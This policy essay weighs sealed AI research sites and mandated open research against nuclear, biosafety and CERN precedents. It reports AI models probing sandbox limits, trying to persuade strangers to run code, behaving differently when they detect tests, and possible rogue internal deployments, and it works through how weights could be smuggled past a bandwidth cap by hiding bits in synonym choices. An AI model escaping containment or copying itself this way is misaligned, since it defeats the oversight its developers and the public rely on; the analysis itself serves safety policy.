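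Simple instructions reduced the models' attempts to reach outside their sandbox by 68% to 96%. Anthropic told the models what type of sandbox they were in and what they could not access, and asked them to stop and report if they lacked permission. Adding two further safeguards reduced unjustified use to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. These measures cost very little compared with a new campus, and labs can adopt them now.

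The scenarios are designed to tempt models, so the percentages do not predict how often models misbehave in normal work. Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in Anthropic's audits, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It also criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

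Such tests are only indirect evidence about a site with no outside connection, because they measure whether a model will use a gap that someone has left for it. No model in these incidents faced a network without gaps. The tests do give a good reason not to rely on a model's restraint. AISI (2026) likewise concluded in its follow-up to the July incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

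If a site had no network connection, the most obvious way left for a model to get out would be to persuade people to help it. Mythos 5 tried to persuade strangers to run its code and failed, but researchers living on a sealed site would work with far more capable models every day, perhaps for years, and would have good reasons to trust them.

### Harm after release

A sealed site can delay a model's release while people look for dangers, and it can prevent the release of a model that seems too dangerous. Once the public can use a model, protection depends on who gets access and on the filters that screen their requests, not on the site's isolation.

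Anthropic already varies access and safety filters by model without a sealed site. It offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, mainly for defensive security work, while the closely related Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A government could require this kind of staged release from any lab, wherever its researchers work.

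Keeping a model inside a closed site also keeps it from people who could use it for defence. After the July break-in, OpenAI argued that models skilled at hacking can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), saying that no company working in secret will solve AI safety and calling for every defender to have broad access to AI. This argument is part of the wider case for publishing research. It is strongest where others will soon have similar models anyway, because a closed site can hold back a dangerous ability only while nobody outside has it. OpenAI expects many outside models, including ones with public weights, to match the abilities of those involved in the incident.

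### A model with the wrong aims

Some models may pursue goals that their developers did not intend, even when everyone around them follows the rules. Isolation can limit the damage such a model does and give researchers time to study it. Isolation can't correct the model's goals, because they come from training, which works the same way at an isolated site.

Training at a sealed site would still have produced the model behind most of the break-in. OpenAI's investigation found that attempts to find hidden files and probe the system's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to this model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model readier to try similar things later.

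Researchers on the site would also have to recognise the problem, and this is getting harder. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed AISI's July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in other companies' models. Almost everything a model meets inside a sealed site really is a test or an internal task, so researchers there would find it hard to tell whether good behaviour would continue outside.

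Anthropic seems to trust its models more than its ability to contain them. Its *Risk Report* (2026) judges severe, hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely", but considers it only "somewhat likely" that the company's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Better isolation could make those safeguards more likely to work, but it would not directly affect the likelihood of misalignment.

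The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks a closed site would fail however carefully people ran it, because nobody has the technical knowledge to build superintelligence safely. MIRI argues in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* that bringing the experts together would not help, just as an international team of alchemists would have been no better at turning lead into gold than a single alchemist.

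MIRI also doubts that the institute's leaders would keep refusing proposals. They might have to turn down thousands over several decades, while capable scientists promised a cure for cancer if they relaxed a little. MIRI compares this with Chernobyl, where operators ran a dangerous test after three earlier attempts had failed, and with the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched after three delays. It argues that stopping a fourth time would have been embarrassing in both cases.

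Those two disasters are weak evidence about institutions in general, because nobody remembers the launches and tests that cautious managers called off. MIRI admits that it is less sure about institutions than about the technical question. The alchemist comparison does not depend on how managers behave, but it applies only to superintelligence. People can often still catch the dangers of current models, as the software volunteer did in July.

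Supporters of closed sites can therefore answer that a site would be worth having even if it never built superintelligence. It could hold development below that level for years while inspectors watched and researchers learned to examine models properly. MIRI agrees that any such project would need a ban everywhere else to give it time. The two sides disagree about whether the people at the site would stop before they reached the dangerous level, and whether they would recognise that level in advance.

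A limit that the site's leaders could not raise would address part of MIRI's worry. Bilge's draft treaty includes one, a ceiling on training compute that applies even to the joint laboratory. The expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse describes for a national project would instead decide on training runs one at a time, facing the same pressure to approve each time.

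## What do earlier isolated and open research programmes show?

Both sides of the AI debate cite four earlier cases. During the Second World War, the United States isolated scientists at a remote site to keep a weapon secret. Thirty years later, biologists stopped some of their own experiments until they had worked out how to contain them. The other two cases are the failed attempt to place atomic energy under international control and the success of the physics laboratory CERN.

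### Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, opened its design laboratory on a New Mexico mesa in 1943. The historian Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that the project chose an isolated site because the universities where fission research had begun seemed too likely to leak secrets.

The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the precautions. One fence enclosed the whole community, and a second, more than nine feet high and fitted with an alarm, enclosed the laboratory inside it. Until autumn 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies. From December 1943 censors read all private mail. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mail Censorship* (2018) records that residents had to post their letters unsealed and could not mention their colleagues' names or professions, or how many people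 lived there.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also wanted each person to know only what their job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, wanted scientists to talk freely and accepted tight controls at the site's perimeter in return. They compromised on a weekly colloquium open to scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of the other sites' production schedules, although Los Alamos needed to know them.

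Three people at the laboratory passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union anyway. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who came with the British team, Theodore Hall was the youngest scientist on the site, and David Greenglass was an army machinist. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* notes that they were there at the same time and none knew about the others. Secrets got out when people left the site. Hall first approached Soviet agents while on leave in New York, and Fuchs handed papers to a courier in Santa Fe.

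*Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Groves's security force caught none of these spies, although it tried. An army history quoted in FAS's *Atom Bomb Espionage* praises an agent who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. The FBI and the army did catch people at university laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, so they had more success there than at the most isolated site.

German and Japanese spies never penetrated the project. The Department of Energy says Soviet spying succeeded mainly because sympathisers volunteered out of conviction, and considers it very unlikely that anyone could have kept them all out. Hall, who was 19 when he volunteered, said decades later that he had wanted a balance of power, though Wellerstein suspects that ego also played a part. Many AI researchers also have strong views about whether one company or government should control the technology,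 and checks on debts and foreign relatives would not identify a volunteer like Hall among them.

### How much time the spies saved

The Department of Energy estimates that Soviet spying on the whole project probably brought the first Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs alone had brought it forward by one to two years, according to a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Neither estimate gives a separate figure for Hall, whose material mainly confirmed and added to what Fuchs supplied. The confirmation had some value because Soviet intelligence had at first suspected that reports from its British spies were a trap.

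Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the saving, since Soviet scientists repeated all of the work themselves. When those scientists published their account in the 1990s, they said the intelligence had spared them false trails but left many questions unanswered, according to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*.

They also needed uranium. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. A Soviet team had found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in a German town that year, and the project's scientific head estimated that this saved a year in building the first reactor. This one lucky find may therefore have saved almost as much time as all the spying did, by the low estimate.

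Compute plays a similar role in AI. A covert project with stolen methods still needs chips, which supports the plans to track chips. But Groves was too confident about uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium, but Soviet prospectors then found all the uranium they needed, most of it in Eastern Europe. A country without access to advanced chips can similarly learn to make its own.

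Saving 12 to 18 months would matter more in AI than it did in the 1940s. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months, as METR found, that lead would equal about two doublings.

The project's secrecy also revealed that it existed. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that British and American scientists had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin to warn him. Publishing had helped the Soviet Union too. Holloway describes how two Soviet physicists used a British paper from 1940 to calculate that a bomb would need only about ten kilograms of uranium. If AI labs suddenly stopped publishing, that would reveal less, because everyone already knows what they are trying to build.

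Wellerstein writes, in reply to a reader, that Groves and other well-informed generals wanted to make the bomb slower and more expensive to copy, and did not expect to keep it from other countries for ever. Los Alamos did better by that standard, since the Soviet Union took four years to match the American test even with three spies inside the laboratory.

### The Soviet closed cities

The Soviet Union copied both the American atomic bomb and the isolated laboratory where it was designed. In 1946 it set up its version of Los Alamos in Sarov, a town that then disappeared from public maps, and other closed cities grew up around its uranium and plutonium plants. Holloway cites official figures of more than 600,000 people in the whole programme by 1951, including miners in East Germany. Many of the builders were prisoners, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

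Isolation did not prevent fast progress. The scientists at Sarov tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, apparently without a stolen design. But isolation helped to hide accidents. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant, next to one of the closed cities, and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government did not publicly admit the explosion until 1989.

No democracy could run a research programme using prison labour and fear of the secret police, but the hidden accident is still relevant to a sealed AI site because the site's auditors could not send reports out.

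### The Asilomar pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack feared that the altered bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz gave up the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the later controversy to this episode.

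In July 1974 a group led by Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type added genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and the other joined such DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced most of the ban with rules.

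*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out those rules, which required precautions to match the estimated risk. Researchers would work behind physical barriers, use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and put off the most dangerous experiments. Today's biosafety levels apply the same principle to work with microbes. They run from BSL-1, where washing hands is among the main precautions, to BSL-4, where staff work behind airlocks and either wear sealed suits or handle microbes in sealed cabinets.

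Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop before anyone gets hurt. But stopping was easier for them than it would be for AI companies, because few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public grants, and none had a product to sell. Yi shows how soon this changed. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. The biotechnology company Genentech was founded in 1976, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. AI labs already face similar commercial pressure, which is partly why the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government help rather than a voluntary pause.

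### Escapes from containment

Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, count 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths. The SARS virus escaped from high-containment laboratories six times in 2003 and 2004, including once from a BSL-4 laboratory. The table lists some of the leaks they review.

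| Place and year | Facility | What went wrong | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Soviet military anthrax plant | Staff removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it | 66 deaths |
| Singapore, 2003 | BSL-3 laboratory | SARS virus had contaminated samples of another virus | One infection |
| Taipei, 2003 | BSL-4 laboratory | A scientist in a hurry cleaned up a waste spill without proper protection | One infection |
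| Beijing, 2004 | BSL-3 laboratory | Partly unknown; one student failed to kill the virus in a sample | 11 infections, one death |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Animal disease institute and vaccine plant | A damaged pipe leaked waste containing foot-and-mouth virus | 1,578 animals culled; about £200 million lost |
| Lanzhou, 2019 | Vaccine factory | Expired disinfectant left live bacteria in waste gas | 10,528 infections |

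These figures do not show how often containment fails. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, and nobody knows how much work was done without an accident. The 70 leaks also include some from vaccine factories and weapons plants, which tell us little about a well-run BSL-4 laboratory. A separate review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 reported infections from research and clinical laboratories between 2000 and 2024, with eight deaths linked to research laboratories. It also warns that many cases go unreported.

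The causes are more informative than the totals. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a survey in which 69.3% of incidents involved procedural mistakes by staff. At Pirbright, people knew about the damaged pipes but had not repaired them. OpenAI's models also got out through an ordinary internal service, and the first warning signs did not lead to a lasting repair. An AI site would need people whose job is to keep looking for mundane faults like these for years.

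In Singapore and Taipei, health officials traced and quarantined each infected person's contacts, and nobody else fell ill. Officials could not contain a model's weights this way once strangers have copied them. Unlike a virus, some of the models tested in 2026 also looked for a way out.

Containment laboratories usually confine microbes but not researchers, who publish most of their findings. Biology is therefore a closer precedent for the AI Futures Project's open plan, which would make research public and guard the weights, than for a site whose staff cannot leave.

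### Bohr's open world and the Baruch Plan

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had advised Los Alamos, thought secrecy would cause an arms race. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, and Churchill refused. In 1950 Bohr wrote an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world", in which countries would have full access to information about one another and therefore less reason to suspect each other.

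Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began studying the Soviet programme but had changed his mind by the time he finished. He thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans told him. He still thinks they should have told Stalin about theirs, since he already knew of it from his spies and candour might have reduced the bitterness that followed. Bohr's idea never had a real test, and the best evidence about how Stalin would have responded is discouraging.

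In March 1946 an American group, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed a more practical scheme in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, themselves. The group did not trust inspection alone, because an inspector at a national plant would have to work out what its owners intended. Under its scheme, a secret national plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no government could get far ahead by seizing those on its territory.

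MAGIC and the other designated-site proposals for AI use the same reasoning. If only one body may train frontier models, inspectors who find a frontier training run elsewhere don't need to determine its purpose. But the atomic scheme depended on separating dangerous work from safe work, which is harder in AI because the same chips can train models and run them.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the scheme to the United Nations in June 1946. He added requirements that violators be punished and that no country could use its veto to prevent it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of the year, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it stalled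 in the Security Council. By then Congress had passed the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted the sharing of nuclear information even with Britain.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had made the bomb his top priority two weeks after Hiroshima, and Holloway says that the two governments never discussed the substance of international control before the talks opened. Both sides saw that the sequence of steps the Americans proposed would leave one country with bombs and the other without. The United States and China both have capable AI labs, so an agreement need not leave either country without the technology. They would still have to decide who lets inspectors in first and what to do with their existing models. Plan A avoids part of this problem by putting auditors from both countries in the same buildings.

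### CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN near Geneva in 1954. Its convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results public. Thousands of visiting scientists use its machines, and many analyse the data at their home universities.

Hogarth cited CERN as proof that governments can take the profit motive out of big science. CERN shows that governments can share an expensive machine for decades and publish the results. But it never had a monopoly, and American laboratories competed with it for most of its history. Its members pooled their money because the accelerators cost too much for most of them to build alone, and nobody could make a weapon or a popular product from a newly discovered particle. An AI laboratory on this model could give university researchers the compute they lack. But CERN's history is not evidence that companies would stay out of AI, or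 that governments would keep publishing results that gave them a military advantage.

### Is AI too different from the bomb?

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy on three subjects: who makes the decisions, how safety works, and whether AI development resembles the Manhattan Project. Gibbons partly accepts the comparison on the first subject. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI lab can likewise decide alone to release a model. Both arrangements give one person too much responsibility. But a nuclear weapon could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of launch, while a model does harm later, through the people who use it. Nuclear policy also has no equivalent to giving the public a powerful tool for almost any purpose.

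Designated sites for AI companies would differ from Los Alamos, which had one customer, the government, and could keep its product under guard, because an AI company has to let millions of strangers use its product.

AI models can also be copied almost for free. After Fuchs described the bomb to the Soviet Union, it still had to obtain plutonium, but a thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run them.

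Los Alamos is a better guide to protecting the knowledge people carry in their heads, though far more people would now have to keep secrets. In 1950 Dean said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb. The tally of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* implies that Anthropic has about 5,600 staff and OpenAI about 10,600. Only some of them know important algorithmic secrets, but those who do can take a job with a competitor next month.

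The best reply to Gibbons is that we can still learn about institutions from nuclear history. Guarded scientists leaked information, secrecy hid a serious accident, and rivals refused to trust a shared authority, none of which happened because of uranium's explosive properties. Gibbons's objection is stronger against proposals to control the release of a model as governments control a missile launch, but it only slightly weakens the evidence about spies and inspectors.

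Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues from the Manhattan Project that scientists have a great deal of influence, and so a moral and political responsibility. Events at Los Alamos give some support to this. Groves wanted to put the scientists there in uniform, but backed down when many of those he needed objected. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, thinks that AI companies could learn from the nuclear industry. In one respect, nuclear power is a closer match for AI than the Manhattan Project is, because private companies run reactors for paying customers.

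In *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, Coral proposes the Human Genome Project as a model for AI instead of nuclear weapons. The project's laboratories agreed in 1996 to post new DNA sequences online within a day. They continued to do so while competing with Celera, a private company that used the public data but restricted access to its own. Open research survived the competition, but it also helped the competitor, and a country that published its AI research could expect to help its rivals too.

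Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, distrusts the use of historical precedents such as the nuclear arms race. Tooze argues that people choose them because they know those stories ended tolerably, and take comfort from the comparison without noticing. This is a fair warning about Asilomar and CERN, which both turned out well. It applies less to the Baruch Plan, whose failure left the United States and the Soviet Union to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

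## How would compulsory open research work, and could it backfire?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes an agreement between the United States and China that includes total research transparency. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they build frontier AI, except the model weights. In August 2026, some of the same people proposed a narrower version that the United States could adopt alone, requiring companies to publish only their safety work.

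Neither version would make public what customers do with AI. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo said that labs should publish basically everything about how they train models and what happens in their research clusters. He said that talking to a chatbot is "a separate thing" and should stay private, though critics doubt that governments would respect that privacy.

### Two stores and a public record

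On Plan A's jointly inspected campuses, American and Chinese auditors would make sure every company's computers kept logs. The logs, code and data would go into one of two stores on the campus, and a separate public record would list everything that entered or left.

| Where | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal store | Model weights, the numbers a model computes as it runs, some datasets and some training settings | No human, inside or outside |
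| Transparent internal store | Everything else, including code, prompts and the reasoning that models write out | People inside the security boundary; others on request |
| Public record | All information going in or out, including researchers' instructions and the public's queries | Everyone |

Even the company that trained a model would be unable to look at its weights. That would be stricter than today's practice if researchers do sometimes keep weights on their laptops.

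Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office wants to try a new way of training a model. The researcher's instructions cross the boundary and appear in the public record. The experiment runs on the campus, its code and results are kept in the transparent store, and whatever the researcher asks to see comes back through the public record. A rival in Shanghai can read all of this and request results that the researcher never looked at. Someone who doesn't know what to look for can have an AI on the campus search the store and write a short report.

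Anyone could also buy compute on the campus and use it as the companies' own researchers do. A university group could test a half-trained model or examine the loss curve, which shows how a model's errors shrink during training. Most people could afford only small experiments, but even these can involve fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The campus would need rules about what outsiders may do with a model, because a dangerous experiment would appear in the public log only after it had started.

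### What one megabyte a second lets out

This design puts extremely valuable files next to a data channel that anyone can use. To protect the files, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. People would bid for shares of this allowance in a continuous auction, and a free public database would keep a copy of whatever they took out.

A megabyte holds about 170,000 words of plain English, so at one megabyte per second, roughly two novels could leave every second. That is plenty for code, papers and reports, and a new idea would get out almost at once, but it is not enough for everything in the transparent store. A trillion words of models' written reasoning would take the full capacity for about ten weeks, so people would have to choose what to take out.

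Astral Codex Ten says the limit is low enough that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte takes about 12 days and copying a petabyte takes about 32 years.

| Data | Size of model at two bytes per weight | Time using the whole allowance | Time using 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 500 billion weights | 12 days | 3 years |
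| 2 terabytes | 1 trillion weights | 23 days | 6 years |
| 1 petabyte | 500 trillion weights | 32 years | 3,200 years |

So the claim is wrong for a trillion-weight model if the thief can use the whole allowance. At that rate, copying would take 20 years only if the model had more than 300 trillion weights. The claim would hold for the trillion-weight model if the thief got only about 0.3% of the allowance. That share might be realistic, since a thief who wanted more would have to outbid everyone else and explain a stream of meaningless data in a public record.

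A careful thief, or a model trying to copy itself, would therefore hide the weights in ordinary text. If every word that left the campus carried one hidden bit, for instance through a choice between two synonyms, smuggling out a trillion-weight model would take about three years. The public database would make the hidden copy easier to collect, because an accomplice would be one of thousands of people downloading the same text. It would also give investigators a complete archive to search.

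Compressing the weights would shorten all these times, as would copying from several campuses at once if each had its own allowance. The cap also does not protect the fast links that carry weights to the data centres serving users.

### Publishing only the safety work

Lifland and colleagues proposed the domestic version a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Each frontier company would have to spend at least 70% of its compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it publishes. It could use the remaining 5% to improve its models in private.

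The publication requirement is meant to enforce the safety quota. A regulator would struggle to separate safety research from work that makes models more capable, because many projects do both and the company knows far more about them. Under this proposal, the regulator mostly has to check that the company published the work. A company that used its safety quota to improve its models would pay for all the compute and have to publish the results for its competitors to use.

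Companies would publish all results from this share and nearly all the code. They could get approval in advance to withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and researchers could ask auditors to withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any advance in capabilities became public. Lifland and colleagues allow these exceptions because a lab that had to publish everything might keep its real production code out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less informative about the models people use.

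They would start the safety share at about 5%, small enough to do little harm if a company spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rules worked. They still expect some spillover, and in their forecasts they assume that the published work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which doubles the effect of the private share.

A company could get around the 70% rule by buying training data that an outside customer had generated with the company's own models. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the customers were real.

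These rules would discourage companies from disguising capabilities work as safety work, but would give them little reason to do good safety research. A company could fill its quota with large, dull experiments that are unlikely to produce embarrassing results. Lifland and colleagues would adjust the rules until they produced real safety progress, but someone would then have to judge which research counts, and requiring publication was meant to avoid the need for such judgments.

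Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog saw a weakness in the auditing. The only working example of employee-level access is METR's access at Anthropic, which Anthropic can withdraw. A company could welcome auditors until a finding threatened a training run, then shut them out. The quota would need a law that makes access compulsory.

IFP's similar proposal would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks, and at what level. Once a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff into running models and building applications, or into research that makes further automation safer. Companies would carry on as usual until then, whereas Lifland and colleagues want trials of the safety quota now.

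### What METR could not ask or publish

The case for openness starts with who can judge whether a new model is safe. At present, officials who want an expert opinion based on the latest evidence have to ask the company they are trying to regulate, because only its own experts have seen that evidence. Rival companies would make better critics, since they gain when a competitor's recklessness comes to light, but they too would prefer fewer rules for the whole industry.

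METR has tried to do this job from outside, with more access than most outsiders get. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

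The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn partway through without the public knowing, and each could remove or anonymise its own confidential information. METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to the risk. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says it needs good working relationships with them.

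Cotra, who led the project, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to plan its argument before writing questions, and that each question's connection to the risk had to be obvious. It could ask whether a model reasoned in "neuralese" (internal numbers that people cannot read) instead of written text, and all four companies said their models did not. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed problems nobody had thought to ask about. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

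Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. For months afterwards, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the information. During a related exercise at Anthropic, only one METR employee knew the findings for three weeks, and had to hide them in meetings with a manager. When the group could talk to more of its peers, those peers raised many points the group had missed.

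METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that the missing material would have changed them, but readers have to take METR's word for that. Giving examiners stronger legal access could fix part of the problem without publication, because an examiner who can open any file doesn't need to justify each question. But the examiner still couldn't discuss a puzzling result with a friend at a university. Cotra's case for publication depends on that kind of conversation, because the science is so young that nobody knows in advance which facts will matter.

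### Catching cheats and removing the reason to race

Openness would also make it easier to enforce an agreement. Under government inspection, a company planning a forbidden training run has to fool a small team of busy auditors whose methods it can learn, whereas with public logs it would have to fool every rival and researcher who analysed them, including with techniques invented later. Outsiders could also check whether companies were following vaguer rules. For example, several labs have said that they avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, and outsiders could see whether each lab was keeping to the spirit of that promise.

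Publishing the logs helps only with activity that they record. It would not reveal chips that a government has hidden from the inspectors. Someone would still have to check that the logs are complete, so the public would supplement the auditors rather than replace them.

The AI Futures Project also expects openness to change what companies attempt, which would back up the agreement's direct limits on the pace of research. Its example is neuralese, a way for models to reason without using readable text. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable text so that people can check for bad intentions. But each company has a reason to look for a more efficient method before its rivals find it and, if it succeeds, to persuade regulators that the method is harmless. Under total research transparency, everyone would see the attempt as it began and competitors would share the result at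 once, so a company would gain little by giving up a useful safety check.

Public training records would also make it harder for a company or government to train secret loyalties into a model. The AI Futures Project thinks this would basically remove the threat. That seems too confident, because the plan's store would include some datasets that no human can read, and a secret loyalty could come from one of them. Inspectors would need a way to search these datasets, probably with other AI systems.

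### Bostrom's warning about a closer race

The best-known theoretical argument against openness is older than any of these proposals. In 2017, when leading companies still published much of their work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considered what would happen if they released all their code and ideas as quickly as possible.

Bostrom's main worry was that open research would leave developers close together in the race to superintelligence. If they all have the same methods, only compute and data separate them, so more groups will be near the front. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a month's lead has to skip it or let someone else win. The same applies if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe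 one. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Openness might also make AI systems more alike. Bostrom points out that groups sharing code may build systems with the same hidden flaw, and those systems could then fail in the same way. This could weaken the hope some people have that if many groups have powerful AI, their systems will keep one another in check.

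Bostrom thinks, however, that safety research may gain more from outsiders than other AI research does. Developers find out quickly when a system performs badly, but they can believe for a long time that an unsafe system is safe. Outsiders are less likely to make this mistake. They may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about improving one company's product.

Bostrom therefore judges each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety methods is good as long as it doesn't give away too much else, and openness about a project's goals and who controls it is generally good too. Publishing the science and code is riskier, especially near the end of a race. A lab could publish early and stop later, but nobody would then trust its openness as a promise to share the benefits.

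The main assumption behind Bostrom's warning is that the leader needs a lead because nobody else will wait. Plan A changes this, because under an enforced agreement everyone stops at the same limit and the leader can pause without losing anything. The case for total research transparency therefore depends heavily on the agreement. Without one, publishing everything would bring the competitors closer together while they were still racing. Lifland and colleagues reach much the same conclusion for the United States acting alone, and they limit their domestic proposal to safety research, where Bostrom also found the best case for openness.

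Companies could publish more without any new law. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that employees press their leaders to share more of the science, as was once normal. In 2020, for example, OpenAI described the design, training method and data of its GPT-3 model in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how compute, data and design affect what a model can do. But a company that publishes alone helps its rivals without getting their research in return, which helps explain why the practice faded.

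### Help for covert projects and open-weight models

Anyone who can read the research can use it, including a government running a covert project. The AI Futures Project accepts this and guesses that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak under its plan. The plan relies on chip tracking and slower research to limit the damage. Most improvement would come from larger training runs, which a small secret project can't copy.

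Some published methods would also help a covert project less than others. It could use a better model design straight away, but it would get less from software tailored to chips it doesn't have, or from a technique that works only in very large training runs. One supporter of the plan estimates that around 90% of progress depends on scale. If that is right, published research would help a project that is short of chips much less. But nobody has measured this share well, and a single method that doesn't depend on scale could matter more than the average.

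Another reader worried that a newly published technique might make existing open-weight models much more dangerous. Plan A would ban new advanced open-weight models, but no government can recall the old ones, which anyone can download. Limits on chips help if the technique requires retraining a model from scratch. They help far less if it needs only light retraining or a better way of running the model, because many universities and companies have enough hardware for that. Plan A has no convincing answer to this second kind of technique.

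The AI Futures Project's own scenario shows how such a method might get out. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results with a model that keeps learning while it works. The rest of the world notices within days and begins to argue about banning the technique. American regulators are alarmed, but their Chinese counterparts aren't. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and China eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Transparency has alerted everyone to the danger, but any covert project has also read the results before the governments agree on a response.

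The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes more open science but criticises the plan for leaving out how governments would make such decisions. It argues that countries sign agreements partly to replace threats with rules, whereas this plan ends in two leaders shouting. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design. The member argued that even without one, open research and countries' credible threats to destroy each other's compute would improve on the present situation. That comparison is fair if the agreement survives its first serious dispute, but the missing rules make that less likely.

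### Why being first would still pay

Bostrom gives two reasons a company might race to find a new method even if it had to publish immediately. Copying an idea takes time and effort, so its inventor has a short monopoly even when nothing is secret. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. For instance, a mining company profits from a new way to reach difficult ore in its own mines, even if every competitor copies it.

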